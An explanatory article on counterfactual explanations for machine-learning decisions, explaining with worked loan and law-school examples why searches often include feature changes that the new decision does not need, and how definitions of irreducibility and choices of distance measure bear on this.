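# Counterfactual explanations for machine learning decisions and the problem of irrelevant feature changes

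## What a counterfactual explanation is

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to a machine learning model's input that would have changed the model's decision. The usual example is a bank that refused you a loan at an income of £30,000 but would have approved it at £45,000. Programs find these explanations by searching for an altered version of the input that produces the desired decision. The altered version often includes changes that had no effect on the decision. Someone who reads "with a higher income and four more years at the same address, you would have got the loan" will reasonably conclude that the time at that address mattered, even though it may not have.

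One refusal is enough to introduce the vocabulary. The bank uses a classifier, a program that sorts cases into classes (here "approve" and "refuse") after learning from past loans. Each item of information that goes into it is a feature. Suppose there are three: annual income, existing debt and years at the current address. From these the classifier computes a score, and the bank approves anyone who reaches a threshold of 0.5. Let the invented formula be

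$$f = 0.02 \times \text{income} - 0.01 \times \text{debt} - 0.3$$

with both amounts in thousands of pounds. The address goes in but carries no weight. An applicant with an income of £30,000, a debt of £10,000 and three years at her address scores 0.2, and the bank turns her down.

The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the decision switches. In this simple example it is a straight line: the applicant needs an income of £40,000 plus half her debt, which comes to £45,000. In a neural network the boundary can curve through hundreds of dimensions, and nobody can read it off a formula. Her actual application is the factual input. The same application with £45,000 in the income field is a counterfactual, and the sentence that reports the difference is the counterfactual explanation.

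Most later work starts from the definition in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), which has two halves. The first is that the model returned score p because the variables V had certain values. The second is that if V had had certain other values, and every other variable had stayed constant, the model would have returned score p′. The "because" in the first half covers everything in V. If V includes the address as well as income, the second half stays true, but the first half wrongly makes the address a reason for the refusal. The definition alone doesn't rule this out. Wachter and colleagues add that an ideal counterfactual changes the values as little as possible, and excluding irrelevant features depends entirely on that addition.

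Counterfactual explanations are attractive because they describe how a decision depends on facts outside the model, so nobody has to explain the model's internals. Even a small demonstration network that Wachter and colleagues trained, with two hidden layers of 20 neurons, had 941 weights. The closest earlier work they found in machine learning was a method that deletes words from a document until its class changes.

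### The search

To find a counterfactual, Wachter and colleagues solve

$$\arg\min_{x'}\ \max_{\lambda}\ \lambda\,\bigl(f(x')-y'\bigr)^2 + d(x,x')$$

Here x is the factual input, x′ is a candidate counterfactual, f(x′) is the model's score for the candidate, and y′ is the target score. The first term penalizes the squared difference between f(x′) and y′. The second term, d, measures how far the candidate is from the original input, and the choice of d strongly affects how many features change. The number λ sets the relative weight of the two terms. The search adjusts the input while keeping the model's weights fixed, whereas training adjusts the weights to fit fixed data.

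The maximum over λ rules out candidates that miss the target, because their penalty grows without limit as λ increases. The solution is the nearest of the candidates that hit the target. In practice, λ can't be taken to infinity, so the search solves for x′ at a modest λ, then raises λ and solves again until the score is close enough to the target.

In the toy bank example, suppose that only income can change, that £10,000 counts as a distance of 1, and that the target score is 0.52, just past the threshold. At λ = 5, the best option is to change nothing. At λ = 10, the best candidate has an income of £33,500 and a score of 0.27. At λ = 50, it has an income of £43,500 and a score of 0.47. At λ = 125, the income reaches £45,000 and the score 0.50, which flips the decision. Raising λ further would move the income towards £46,000, adding a margin that the applicant does not need.

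An exact minimum would leave the years at the address unchanged, since changing them adds distance without affecting the score. But a search can get stuck in a local minimum, a point that is better than its neighbours but worse than the best. Wachter and colleagues guard against this by starting from several random values of x′ and keeping the best result. A random start changes every feature, including the years at the address, so the search then has to return the features that don't affect the score to their original values.

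### Five properties

In *counterfactuals*, which describes an R software package, Dandl, Hofheinz and colleagues (2025) list the properties that methods most often aim for. Five recur throughout the field.

- Validity: the altered input really receives the target decision from the model. For the applicant above, £45,000 is valid and £40,000 is not.
- Proximity: the total change is small under the chosen distance. Incomes of £45,000 and £90,000 both win approval, and the first is closer.
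- Sparsity: few features change. Raising her income to £45,000 changes one; raising it to £44,000 and cutting her debt to £8,000 also works, and changes two.
- Plausibility: the counterfactual resembles cases that occur in the data. A debt of minus £20,000 would get her approved on her present income, but no borrower has one.
- Actionability: the person concerned could make the proposed changes. She can perhaps pay off some debt. She cannot change her country of birth, if the bank uses it.

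These requirements are separate and can conflict. As Dandl and colleagues point out, a candidate close to the original tends to get a similar score, which makes it less likely to be valid. Sparsity and proximity usually go together, but not always. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) distinguishes methods that change few features from methods that can change many as long as the overall shift is small. Researchers still measure much the same properties. For example, the benchmark library *CEL* (2026) scores validity, proximity, sparsity and plausibility. It measures plausibility by how probable the counterfactual is under a learned model of the data.

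The counterfactual "£45,000 and seven years at the address" is valid and fairly close, changes only two features, describes an ordinary customer, and requires nothing impossible, so it could do respectably on all five criteria. None of them tests whether the decision would still have flipped without the change in years at the address. One can discover that this change is unnecessary only by trying £45,000 alone.

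### Closest possible worlds

The idea that a counterfactual should change the facts as little as possible comes from philosophy. In the best-known analysis, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactuals* (2019) credits chiefly to David Lewis and Robert Stalnaker, "if A were the case, C would be the case" is true when C holds in all the closest possible worlds in which A holds. A possible world is a complete way things might have been, and Lewis measured closeness by similarity to the actual world. When we ask what would have happened if a glass had fallen, we consider worlds where it falls and the rest goes on as usual, not worlds where it has first been made unbreakable.

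A philosopher assessing a counterfactual starts from A and asks whether C follows, whereas a counterfactual search starts from C, the approval, looks for the nearest world that contains it, and reports how that world differs from ours. The distance d plays the role of Lewis's similarity, so it raises the old question of which respects of similarity count. Lewis first appealed to our ordinary sense of overall similarity. Kit Fine objected in 1975 with a counterexample. We want to say that if President Nixon had pressed a button that launches nuclear missiles, there would have been a nuclear war. Yet a world in which he presses it and a short circuit stops the missiles seems far more like ours than a world after a nuclear war. Lewis answered with a ranked list of what counts towards similarity, and other philosophers found counterexamples to the list. Wachter and colleagues leave the choice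 of measure to the case at hand and suggest giving people several counterfactuals from nearby worlds.

The philosophers' examples also show why an irrelevant change is so easy to miss. "If I had struck this match, it would have lit" is true of a dry match in an ordinary room. "If I had struck this match while humming, it would have lit" is also true, even though the humming has no effect. Other additions do matter. As Nelson Goodman observed in the 1940s, a match struck in a room without oxygen doesn't light. We therefore can't tell just from the truth of a conditional which parts of its if-clause matter. In the same way, a valid counterfactual that includes an irrelevant change is misleading as an explanation even though the conditional is true.

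The "world" in a counterfactual search is also only a row of values in a table. Wachter and colleagues compare their procedure to what the computer scientist Judea Pearl calls "mini-surgeries", which set a variable by hand inside a system of equations. They concede that they naively treat the features as independent. They argue that an accurate causal model linking, say, age, body mass index and number of pregnancies is very hard to build, and that independence is a sensible assumption when looking for errors in the data.

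The assumption that everything else stays the same is much worse for giving advice. As Dandl and colleagues note, a £15,000 rise in income tends to come with a new position and more experience, and by then the applicant is older. They conclude that counterfactuals which leave out causal relations are generally unsuited to recourse, that is, to recommending how to get a different decision in future. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (2026) makes a similar point about a loan applicant who acts on her explanation and assumes it will still hold when she is two years older.

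A feature change is irrelevant when the model's decision did not depend on it, whether or not the feature ought to matter. Wachter and colleagues imagine someone who thinks a person is trustworthy because they are a Capricorn. The star sign explains the belief, even if it has little to do with trustworthiness. Similarly, if a bank's model uses star signs, then the star sign is relevant to its decision, and a good counterfactual should reveal that.

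### What the explanation is for

Wachter and colleagues name three things a person might want from an explanation: to understand why the decision was made, to have grounds for contesting it, and to learn what to change to get a better result next time. An unneeded change in the explanation interferes with each aim in a different way.

For understanding, the harm is a false belief. The applicant comes away thinking that the bank distrusts people who have moved recently.

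Someone who wants to contest the decision has more at stake. A company may hold tens of thousands of items about her, and she can use a counterfactual to find the few to check. If one of the changes in it, such as a change to her address history, was not needed for the new decision, she can prove that the bank had that item wrong, get it corrected, and still not get the loan. The problem is worse where the feature is race or sex. Wachter and colleagues argue that, with the kinds of distance they use, a counterfactual that changes someone's race shows that the decision depended on race. They warn that a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged does not prove that race played no part. Their argument is sound only if the change of race was needed for the new decision. If a faulty search left in an unnecessary change of race, the counterfactual will appear to show discrimination that did not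 occur.

Someone trying to do better next time would waste effort on the irrelevant change, in this example by staying put for four years. Wachter and colleagues also suggest that a company could contractually commit to granting the outcome to anyone who meets the terms of the counterfactual within a set period. Under such a contract, the applicant would have to make the irrelevant change even though the model never required it.

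### European law

In 2017 Wachter and colleagues argued that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's data protection law, contained no legally binding right to an explanation. The EU's highest court has since ruled that it does contain one. The case began when an Austrian mobile operator refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The information Dun & Bradstreet later gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

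In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled on 27 February 2025 that Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR gives people subject to automated decisions "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the decision-making mechanism works and the result it produced. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed account of every step satisfies that right. If the company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides how much the person may see.

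One paragraph of the judgment comes close to endorsing counterfactuals. The Court wrote that, for profiling of this kind, the referring Vienna court "could, inter alia" find it sufficiently transparent and intelligible to tell the person how far a variation in her data would have led to a different result. This allows the national court to accept counterfactuals but does not oblige lenders to supply them, and the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), also uses "could". The ruling may matter beyond data protection. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence In Law* (2026) treats the GDPR as an important guide to the explanations that the EU's Consumer Credit Directive requires, because the two laws use similar wording.

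In the judgment, the Court of Justice of the European Union also says that the person must be able to understand which of her data were used in the decision. A counterfactual that mentions only income does not show that debt also counted, so a lender that offered nothing else might not meet this requirement. Adding the applicant's years at her address would not help, because changing that number could not have changed the result, and the Court sees the main purpose of the information as enabling her to give her point of view and contest the decision.

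## What makes a feature change irrelevant

People call a change in a counterfactual irrelevant for several reasons, which support different conclusions. One is that the model never uses the feature, as with years at the address in the invented bank's formula.

A feature change can be irrelevant even when the model uses the feature, if the decision would flip without the change. Suppose a search returns an income of £46,000 and a debt of £8,000 for the applicant who owes £10,000. Debt changes the decision for some applicants, but with an income of £46,000 she would get the loan even if she still owed £10,000.

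And sometimes the flip needs the change, but the feature has no link to the outcome that the model is supposed to predict, as with a bank's model that uses star signs. Fernández-Loría, Provost and Han (2020), in *Explaining Data-Driven Decisions made by AI Systems*, insist on this distinction: a counterfactual identifies what caused the system's decision, which need not be what causes anything in the world. For someone checking the model, such a change is useful. As *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) points out, it may reveal that the model learned a shortcut from its training data. (It may also be a suppressor variable, which is unrelated to the outcome but helps the model cancel noise in another feature.)

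The word "spurious" is ambiguous here. A spurious correlation is one that a model relies on when it shouldn't, while a spurious change in a counterfactual is one that the decision doesn't depend on.

A feature change can be irrelevant in three senses. First, the model may never use the feature, such as a loan applicant's address, though one applicant's case can't establish that. Second, the change may not be needed to flip this decision, as when the applicant would have got the loan without cutting their debt. Undoing the change tests this. Third, the feature may have no link to the outcome, which is the objection when someone says the bank should not be using it. Settling that takes facts about who repays. Researchers mean the second sense when they blame a distance measure or an optimiser for superfluous changes, or prune a counterfactual afterwards. They mean the third when they complain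 that an image classifier relies on the background. Pruning would rightly keep the background change, because the decision depended on it.

Saying that a model uses a feature can mean that the feature affects the model's score or that it affects the decision. Fernández-Loría and colleagues construct a score from three yes-or-no features, A₁ + A₂ + 10A₁A₃ + 10A₂A₃, and a system that says yes when the score is at least 1. With all three features present, the score is 22, and removing A₃ drops it to 2. A standard method for dividing the score among the features gives A₃ the most credit, 10 points compared with 6 for each of the others. But A₃ never changes a decision, because it adds to the score only when A₁ or A₂ has already brought the score to the threshold, so it doesn't belong in any counterfactual explanation.

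### Five changes, one of them idle

*On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (Albini, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The paper describes changing ones to zeros, but the sets of changes it lists result from changing zeros to ones, so this section uses that direction.

An applicant has five yes-or-no features, all at 0, and the bank refuses her. The bank approves anyone who has feature 1 and also has either feature 2 or both 3 and 4:

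$$F(x) = x_1 \wedge \bigl(x_2 \vee (x_3 \wedge x_4)\bigr)$$

A search returns an approved counterfactual with all five features changed to 1. Undoing the changes shows which ones mattered. Undoing the change to feature 1 removes the approval whatever other changes remain, so that change is necessary. Undoing only the change to feature 2 keeps the approval because features 3 and 4 are still at 1, and undoing only the change to feature 3 keeps it because feature 2 is still at 1. Undoing both removes it. The changes to features 2, 3 and 4 are therefore not individually necessary, but each is a needed part of some set of changes that suffices for approval. The change to feature 5 is spurious because it makes no difference in any combination.

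There are 16 ways to keep or undo the first four changes, and five of them end in approval: keeping {1,2}, {1,2,3}, {1,2,4}, {1,3,4} or {1,2,3,4}. Only {1,2} and {1,3,4} contain no change that could be undone without losing the approval.

One can also grade the changes by importance using the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing credit for a joint result among its contributors. It adds the changes one at a time in every possible order and gives each change the average difference it makes. In this example, exactly one change in each order turns the refusal into an approval, so a feature's share is the fraction of orders in which its change does this. Feature 5 never does, so only the 24 orders of the other four matter. Feature 3 produces the approval only when 1 and 4 come before it and 2 comes after, which happens in two orders. Feature 4 likewise produces it in two orders.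 Feature 2 produces it when 1 comes before it and at least one of 3 and 4 comes after, which happens in six orders. Feature 1 produces it in the other 14. The shares of features 1 to 5 are therefore 7/12, 3/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 0, whereas counting changes would give all five features the same importance.

The shares still leave out information that the sets contain. An approved applicant with all five features loses the loan if she loses feature 1, features 2 and 3, or features 2 and 4. These sets differ from the ones above, because losing feature 1 is enough by itself, but the shares are identical. In the simplest case, given by Fernández-Loría and colleagues, two features get half the credit each whether flipping the decision requires changing both or only either one. In another of their examples, changing a feature alone flips the decision, but its share is zero because it helps in some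 orders and hurts equally in others. A share of zero therefore doesn't prove that a change is spurious, although a spurious change always has a share of zero.

### Irreducible and weakly irreducible

Let x be the factual input, x′ the counterfactual, and C the set of features on which they differ. F is the decision, which has two possible values. For any subset S of C, write x′₋S for the counterfactual with the changes in S undone. The counterfactual is irreducible if

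$$F(x'_{-S}) \neq F(x') \quad \text{for every non-empty } S \subseteq C$$

so that undoing any of the changes, alone or together, loses the new decision. Albini and colleagues call this maximal sparsity. Their weaker condition excludes only spurious changes. A counterfactual is weakly irreducible if

$$\text{for every } i \in C \text{ there is an } S \subseteq C \setminus \{i\} \text{ with } F(x'_{-S}) \neq F(x'_{-(S \cup \{i\})})$$

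which means that each change makes a difference in at least one combination. (The formula in the body of their paper is too loose: every counterfactual meets it, because undoing all the changes always brings back the old decision. The version above follows their proofs.) In the example, {1,2}, {1,3,4} and {1,2,3,4} are weakly irreducible. {1,2,3} is not, since feature 3 does nothing without feature 4.

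Testing the changes one at a time does not always show whether a smaller set would work. For example, a hallway light may have three switches, any of which turns it on or off. If the light is off, flipping all three turns it on. Undoing any one flip turns it off again, so each flip is necessary as long as the other two are kept. But undoing two flips leaves the light on, so the set of three can be reduced to one. This can't happen in the loan example, where every change either helps towards approval or does nothing.

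A counterfactual with the fewest changes is always irreducible, but an irreducible one may not have the fewest changes. For example, {1,3,4} is irreducible, but {1,2} gets the loan with one fewer change. Albini and colleagues describe maximal sparsity in words as having the least number of changes, but their formula admits {1,3,4}, and they list it. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* defines the two kinds of explainer separately. Irreducibility is the property that matters for removing irrelevant changes, because none of the changes in {1,3,4} can be dropped without losing the loan. An applicant may also find those three changes easier to make than the two in {1,2}.

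Whether a change is irrelevant also depends on whether the new values are fixed. The counterfactual "£44,000 income and £8,000 debt" is irreducible by the definition above, because the applicant is rejected if either value goes back. But if the values can vary, an income of £45,000 would get her the loan with her debt unchanged. Logic-based research on explanation usually lets the values vary. *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations* (Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva, 2026) defines a contrastive explanation as a set of features for which some new values flip the decision, and which contains no smaller set that could do the same. Income and debt together don't meet this definition, because changing income alone can flip the decision. The debt cut is needed at an income of £44,000, but the applicant could get a loan without it if her income were higher.

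Fernández-Loría and colleagues define a counterfactual explanation as a set of features that is causal, meaning that resetting them to values chosen in advance changes the decision, and irreducible, meaning that resetting any smaller part of the set does not. The chosen values might be population averages. Using data from the loan platform Lending Club, they simulated a lender that refused anyone whose predicted risk of default exceeded 23%. One refused applicant wanted $28,000, which was $16,122 above the average loan. Resetting the amount to the average changed the decision, so the loan amount was an explanation by itself. They then replaced the averages with values predicted from similar applicants whom the system would approve. The loan amount was only $123 above its new value, and the sole explanation was the applicant's income, which was $32,568 below its new value. Changing the comparison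 values therefore changed which features counted as relevant, even though the model and the applicant stayed the same.

Ignatiev and colleagues measured how often existing programs return changes that the new decision did not need. For each counterfactual they computed a minimal set of features whose values guarantee the new decision. If that set omits a changed feature, the change was unneeded, because the decision holds whatever value the feature takes, the old one included. With boosted trees, models that add up many small decision trees, this happened to:

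- 99.2% of counterfactuals from an implementation of Wachter and colleagues' method
- 22.6% from DiCE, a program that here sampled random changes and then trimmed them
- 0.7% from Growing Spheres, which searches outwards from the factual input in widening rings and then tries to undo changes

With small neural networks, the figures were 82.6%, 9.2% and 6.1%. The real shares may be higher but not lower, since a guaranteeing set may include a change that this counterfactual does not need. The first program aimed for a probability of 1 for the new class, far beyond the decision boundary, which may have inflated its figure.

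Irrelevance can also be defined for a feature rather than for a change to it. *Feature Necessity & Relevancy in ML Classifier Explanations* (Huang, Cooper and colleagues, 2022) studies whether a sensitive feature can occur in any explanation of a decision. It treats a feature as irrelevant to a decision if the feature occurs in no minimal explanation. *Rigorous Feature Importance Scores based on Shapley Value and Banzhaf Index* (2025) and *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) follow the same approach. The same features are irrelevant whether the explanations list facts that guarantee the decision or features that could flip it. For the refused applicant with five zeros, only feature 5 is irrelevant. For someone approved on features 1 and 2 alone, features 3 and 4 are irrelevant as well, although the same model uses them for other people.

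### What one can demand of an explainer

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* moves from single counterfactuals to explainers, which are programs that take any case and return explanations. It proves which requirements on explainers conflict. Its running example is a classifier that chooses an outing from the temperature and a friend's favourite activity. The classifier picks the beach whenever it is hot. It picks the mountain if it is mild and the friend likes climbing, or if it is freezing and she likes skiing. Otherwise it picks the cinema.

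The paper sets out nine requirements, or axioms. Three are general:

- Success: every case gets at least one explanation.
- Non-Triviality: no explanation is empty.
- Equivalence: cases with the same decision get the same explanations.

Three suit explanations that point to facts about the case:

- Feasibility: the explanation contains only facts that hold in the case.
- Coreness: it contains only facts shared by every case with that decision.
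- Sceptical Validity: replacing those facts with any other values changes the decision.

Three suit explanations that propose new values:

- Novelty: the explanation contains only values that the case lacks.
- Weak Validity: putting the values into this case changes its decision.
- Strong Validity: no case with those values gets the original decision.

Seven combinations are impossible, and all seven include Success. The two mountain trips show one of these conflicts. Equivalence requires the same explanation for both trips, and Feasibility requires that explanation to contain only facts true of both. But one trip has mild weather and climbing, and the other has freezing weather and skiing, so they have no facts in common. The explanation must therefore be empty, which violates Non-Triviality, or missing, which violates Success.

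The compatible requirements define five kinds of counterfactual. "Sceptical" ones hold however the details turn out, and "credulous" ones hold for one particular alternative.

| Kind | Example | Exists for every case? |
|---|---|---|
| Global necessary reason | If it were not hot, the choice would never be the beach | No |
| Sceptical necessary reason | For a climber on a mild day: at any other temperature, not the mountain | No |
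| Global sufficient reason | If it is hot, the choice is never the cinema | Yes |
| Sceptical sufficient reason | For a reader on a freezing day: if it were hot, never the cinema | No |
| Credulous sufficient reason | For the same reader: if she liked skiing, not the cinema | Yes |

Unlike global sufficient reasons, sceptical ones may use only values that the case lacks. The last example is credulous because it depends on the cold. On a mild day, the skier goes to the cinema too. Nearly all existing programs, including those that minimise a distance, produce the credulous kind.

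None of the validity axioms excludes irrelevant changes. For the reader on a freezing day, "if it were hot and she liked climbing" satisfies even Strong Validity, although the heat alone would change the decision. Of the nine axioms, only Coreness excludes irrelevant values, and no explainer can satisfy it together with Success and Non-Triviality. An explainer that always gives an answer therefore needs irreducibility as an additional requirement. It can always meet this requirement because every counterfactual contains an irreducible one.

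### Features that stay the same

Even an irreducible counterfactual is not a complete list of the features that mattered. Someone who sees only {1,2} might conclude that features 3 and 4 had no bearing on her refusal, but changing {1,3,4} would also have got her the loan. This is the converse error of inferring that the unchanged features were irrelevant because the changed ones were needed.

The new decision can also depend on features that don't change. Ignatiev and colleagues use a classifier that returns yes if features 1 and 2 are both present, or if feature 3 is. For someone who has only feature 1, the decision is no. Adding feature 2 changes it to yes only because feature 1 is already present, but the counterfactual doesn't mention feature 1. Their explanations also list the support, the features that must keep their values to guarantee the new decision. Across 3,755 decisions on 21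 datasets, the explanations for boosted trees changed two features on average and relied on eight others keeping their values. For neural networks, they changed two and relied on about 21. This standard is strict, because the guarantee must cover every combination of the remaining values, including ones that no real person has, but the figures give an idea of how many relevant features a short counterfactual omits.

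The error matters most for protected attributes such as race. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam, using data known to produce a bias against Black students. They then looked for changes that would have given each student an average score. With race restricted to the two values in the data, every counterfactual they show for a Black student changed the student's race to white, while those for white students left race unchanged. One white student with a below-average prediction needed only slightly better grades and a much better exam result. Race does not appear in that explanation, although the network used it.

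To find out whether race affected a decision, one has to vary race. Wachter and colleagues mention a test from fairness research in which the decision must stay the same when the person's race or sex is changed. Changing only that attribute can still miss a dependence. For the refused applicant with five zeros, switching on feature 3 alone doesn't change the decision, but feature 3 is still relevant because switching it on together with features 1 and 4 would have got her the loan.

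## How the distance measure and the optimiser spread changes

The way a search measures distance largely determines which features it changes. A linear score, which multiplies each feature by a fixed weight and adds up the results, makes this easy to calculate. Suppose the score must rise by g to flip the decision. If wᵢ is the weight of feature i and δᵢ is the change to it, the changes must satisfy

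$$w_1\delta_1 + w_2\delta_2 + \dots + w_n\delta_n = g$$

and the search looks for the cheapest set that does.

One common cost is the squared Euclidean distance, which is the sum of the squared changes. Pushing feature i slightly further raises this cost at a rate of 2δᵢ and the score at a rate of wᵢ. At the cheapest solution, the ratio between the two rates is the same for every feature, since otherwise the search could save by moving one feature less and another more. Each change is therefore proportional to its weight:

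$$\delta_i = \frac{g\,w_i}{\lVert w\rVert^2}, \qquad \lVert w\rVert^2 = w_1^2 + \dots + w_n^2$$

The square of a small number is tiny, so the first small change to each feature adds almost nothing to the squared distance. Every feature with any weight therefore changes, even if it barely affects the score.

The other common measure is the L1 distance, which adds up the sizes of the changes without squaring them. Each unit of change to a feature therefore adds the same amount to the distance, however much that feature has already changed. The solution with the smallest distance changes only the feature with the largest absolute weight.

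With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.01 and a gap of 1, minimising the squared distance changes the three features by about 1.47, 0.88 and 0.03. Minimising the L1 distance changes only the first, by 2. The squared distance is 2.94 for the spread-out solution and 4 for the single change, while the L1 distance is 2.38 for the spread-out solution and 2 for the single change.

Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, derive the same formula for Wachter and colleagues' search with a linear score and squared distance. In their general solution, λ, which sets the balance between reaching the target and staying close, affects the total size of the change but not each feature's share of it, so tuning λ can't concentrate the change in fewer features. A neural network has no fixed weight for each feature, but near any given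 input its gradient, which is how fast the score changes with each feature, plays the same role. *Exploring Energy Landscapes for Minimal Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) chooses Euclidean distance to encourage small changes in all dimensions, and suggests L1 for anyone who wants changes in only a few. Euclidean distance remains popular, according to the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025).

The tiny third change is necessary if the search stops exactly at the threshold, because undoing the move of 0.03 leaves the score 0.0003 short. But the target is often set past the threshold. Suppose it is a rise of 2 when 1 is enough. All the moves double, and the first feature alone now raises the score by 1.47, which is enough to flip the decision. The other two add only 0.53 between them, which is too little to flip it without the first. Both are now spurious, because neither makes a difference in any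 combination. The program that Ignatiev and colleagues tested, which had a target probability of 1, was prone to this.

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020) introduced DiCE in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*. They reduce the overshoot with a penalty that falls to zero once the prediction is safely past the threshold. By their formula, this happens at a probability of about 0.73, so some overshoot remains.

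### Putting features on one scale

The calculation above treats one unit of every feature as equally large, which makes little sense for pounds and years. Wachter and colleagues recommend dividing each feature's change by its median absolute deviation (MAD) in the data:

$$\text{MAD}_k = \text{median}_j\,\bigl|X_{j,k} - \text{median}_l(X_{l,k})\bigr|, \qquad d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\text{MAD}_k}$$

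Here X_{j,k} is the value of feature k for person j. If five customers earn £20,000, £25,000, £30,000, £40,000 and £200,000, the median is £30,000. The distances from it are £10,000, £5,000, 0, £10,000 and £170,000, and their median, the MAD, is £10,000. A £10,000 rise in income therefore counts as a distance of 1. It would still count as 1 if the richest customer earned £2 million. The standard deviation and the range, which other programs use, would become much larger, so changes in income would count for much less. *Realistic Counterfactual Explanations via Denial Constraints* (2026) still describes MAD as a common way to put features on one scale.

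Scaling can change which feature raises the score most per unit of distance. With scaled L1, the search changes the feature with the largest product of weight and MAD. In the invented bank's formula, £1,000 of extra income adds 0.02 to the score and £1,000 less debt adds 0.01. If the MAD is £10,000 for income and £30,000 for debt, one unit of distance adds 0.2 through income but 0.3 through debt, so the search changes debt, although its weight is half that of income.

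The refused applicant needs another 0.3, and the nearest counterfactual gives her a debt of minus £20,000. If the search rules out negative debts, the nearest counterfactual clears the £10,000 she owes, which adds 0.1, and raises her income to £40,000, which adds the rest. Its distance is 1.33, compared with 1.5 for raising her income alone to £45,000. Minimising L1 distance therefore changes two features, even though changing one would be enough, because debt adds the most per unit of distance but can't go below zero.

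Russell (2019), in *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, also found in real credit data that the nearest explanation does not always change the fewest entries. For one person rated a bad risk, the nearest explanation changed two entries, so that the record showed no missed payment and the time since the last credit inquiry was 24 months instead of 0. A more distant explanation changed only the average age of the accounts, from 78 months to 298. The number of changes rose and fell from nearest to furthest in Russell's lists of explanations.

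MAD also fails for yes-or-no features. More than half of people usually share one value, so the median distance from the median is zero and the formula divides by zero. Russell uses a scaled standard deviation for these features instead. The same problem affects any numeric feature that has the same value for most people, such as a count of missed payments when most customers have none.

### Five law students and three distances

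Wachter and colleagues' experiment with a law-school network shows how much the choice of distance measure matters in a trained model. The network predicts first-year grades from race, earlier grades and an entrance exam. For each of five students, they searched for the changes that would lead to an average prediction, using three distance measures.

They tried the plain squared distance, then a version that divides each squared difference by the feature's standard deviation, then the L1 distance with each difference divided by the feature's median absolute deviation (MAD). They kept race at a valid value by running each search once with the student as white and once as Black, and keeping the closer result. In the table, each pair of numbers is a grade average followed by a test score.

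| Student | Actual | Plain squared | Scaled squared | Scaled L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, white | 3.1, 39.0 | 1.5, 38.4 | 3.0, 34.0 | 3.1, 34.0 |
| 2, white | 3.7, 48.0 | −1.6, 45.9 | 3.5, 33.1 | 3.7, 32.4 |
| 3, Black | 3.3, 28.0 | 5.3, 28.9 | 3.4, 33.4 | 3.3, 33.5 |
| 4, Black | 2.4, 28.5 | 4.8, 29.4 | 2.6, 35.7 | 2.4, 35.8 |
| 5, white | 2.7, 18.3 | 8.4, 20.6 | 2.9, 34.1 | 2.7, 34.9 |

Under all three distances, the two Black students also become white, and the white students stay white.

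The plain squared distance counts one grade point the same as one mark on the test, so the search mostly changes the grades. Student 2 ends up with a negative grade average, and three others exceed 4.0, the usual American maximum. The scaled squared distance gives believable grades but still changes both numbers for every student. With the scaled L1 distance, the grades don't change. For student 1, the two scaled distances give the same test score to one decimal place, so lowering the grade average from 3.1 to 3.0 made almost no difference. Someone who saw only the scaled squared result would think that the grades had mattered.

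The researchers had to fix the value of race because an ordinary gradient search treats it as a number that can take any value. When they left it free, the plain squared distance gave race values such as 0.3, 0.9 and −1.0, where 0 means white and 1 means Black. Limiting the values to between 0 and 1 would have ruled out −1.0 but not 0.3. Even with scaled L1, the search moved student 1's race from 0 to 0.1 and lowered the test score to 35.0 instead of 34.0, so the change in race replaced one mark of the change in test score.

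Fixing each category in turn soon becomes impractical. Russell estimates that it would take about four million runs per explanation on the credit data. DiCE's gradient version instead represents each category as a number between 0 and 1, penalises sets of numbers that don't add up to 1, and picks the largest at the end. But this rounding can create an unneeded change. If a search moves "owns a home" from 0 to 0.55 and "rents" from 1 to 0.45, the program reports a full switch to owning, nearly twice the change that the search relied on. That larger change may make another change in the same counterfactual unnecessary. Rounding back to the original category can undo the new decision.

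### What the optimiser leaves behind

The changes described so far come from the distance measure, so even a perfect search would make them. Real searches often also change features that the model ignores, because the searches start from random values and stop before fully restoring the original ones. A perfect search would leave those features unchanged.

Suppose the applicant has spent three years at her address and the search happens to start from eleven. The score doesn't depend on this number, so only the distance term moves it back towards three. With a squared distance, each step removes a fixed fraction of the remaining difference. If that fraction is a tenth, the search is at 6.8 years after seven steps and 3.04 after fifty. A program that stops at step seven because the decision has flipped will report that she needed about seven years at the address.

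L1 has a different problem, because its gradient has the same size at any distance from the original value. The search therefore approaches three years in equal steps and usually misses it. With steps of 0.3 years, it goes from 3.2 to 2.9 and back again. Russell points out that the solutions with few changes lie exactly where the gradient jumps, so an ordinary gradient search has trouble settling on them. The true L1 minimum leaves some features unchanged, but the search may only get close to that minimum.

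Some programs therefore ignore small differences. *GradCFA* (Sanderson, Mao and Woo, 2026) counts a feature as changed only if it moves by at least a tolerance that the user sets. This shortens the list of changes, but the listed changes alone may no longer form a valid counterfactual. In the linear example that stopped exactly at the threshold, leaving out the move of 0.03 would mean the desired decision was not reached. DiCE can instead return features with small changes to their original values while checking that the decision holds.

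The search could instead minimise the number of changed features directly. Mothilal and colleagues leave this count out of their objective because it is non-convex, and *Actionable and diverse counterfactual explanations incorporating domain knowledge and plausibility constraints* (2025) rules it out of gradient searches for the same reason. The count also gives a gradient search no direction. Moving the applicant's address history from eleven years to ten brings it closer to the real value of three, but the count stays the same until the search reaches exactly three.

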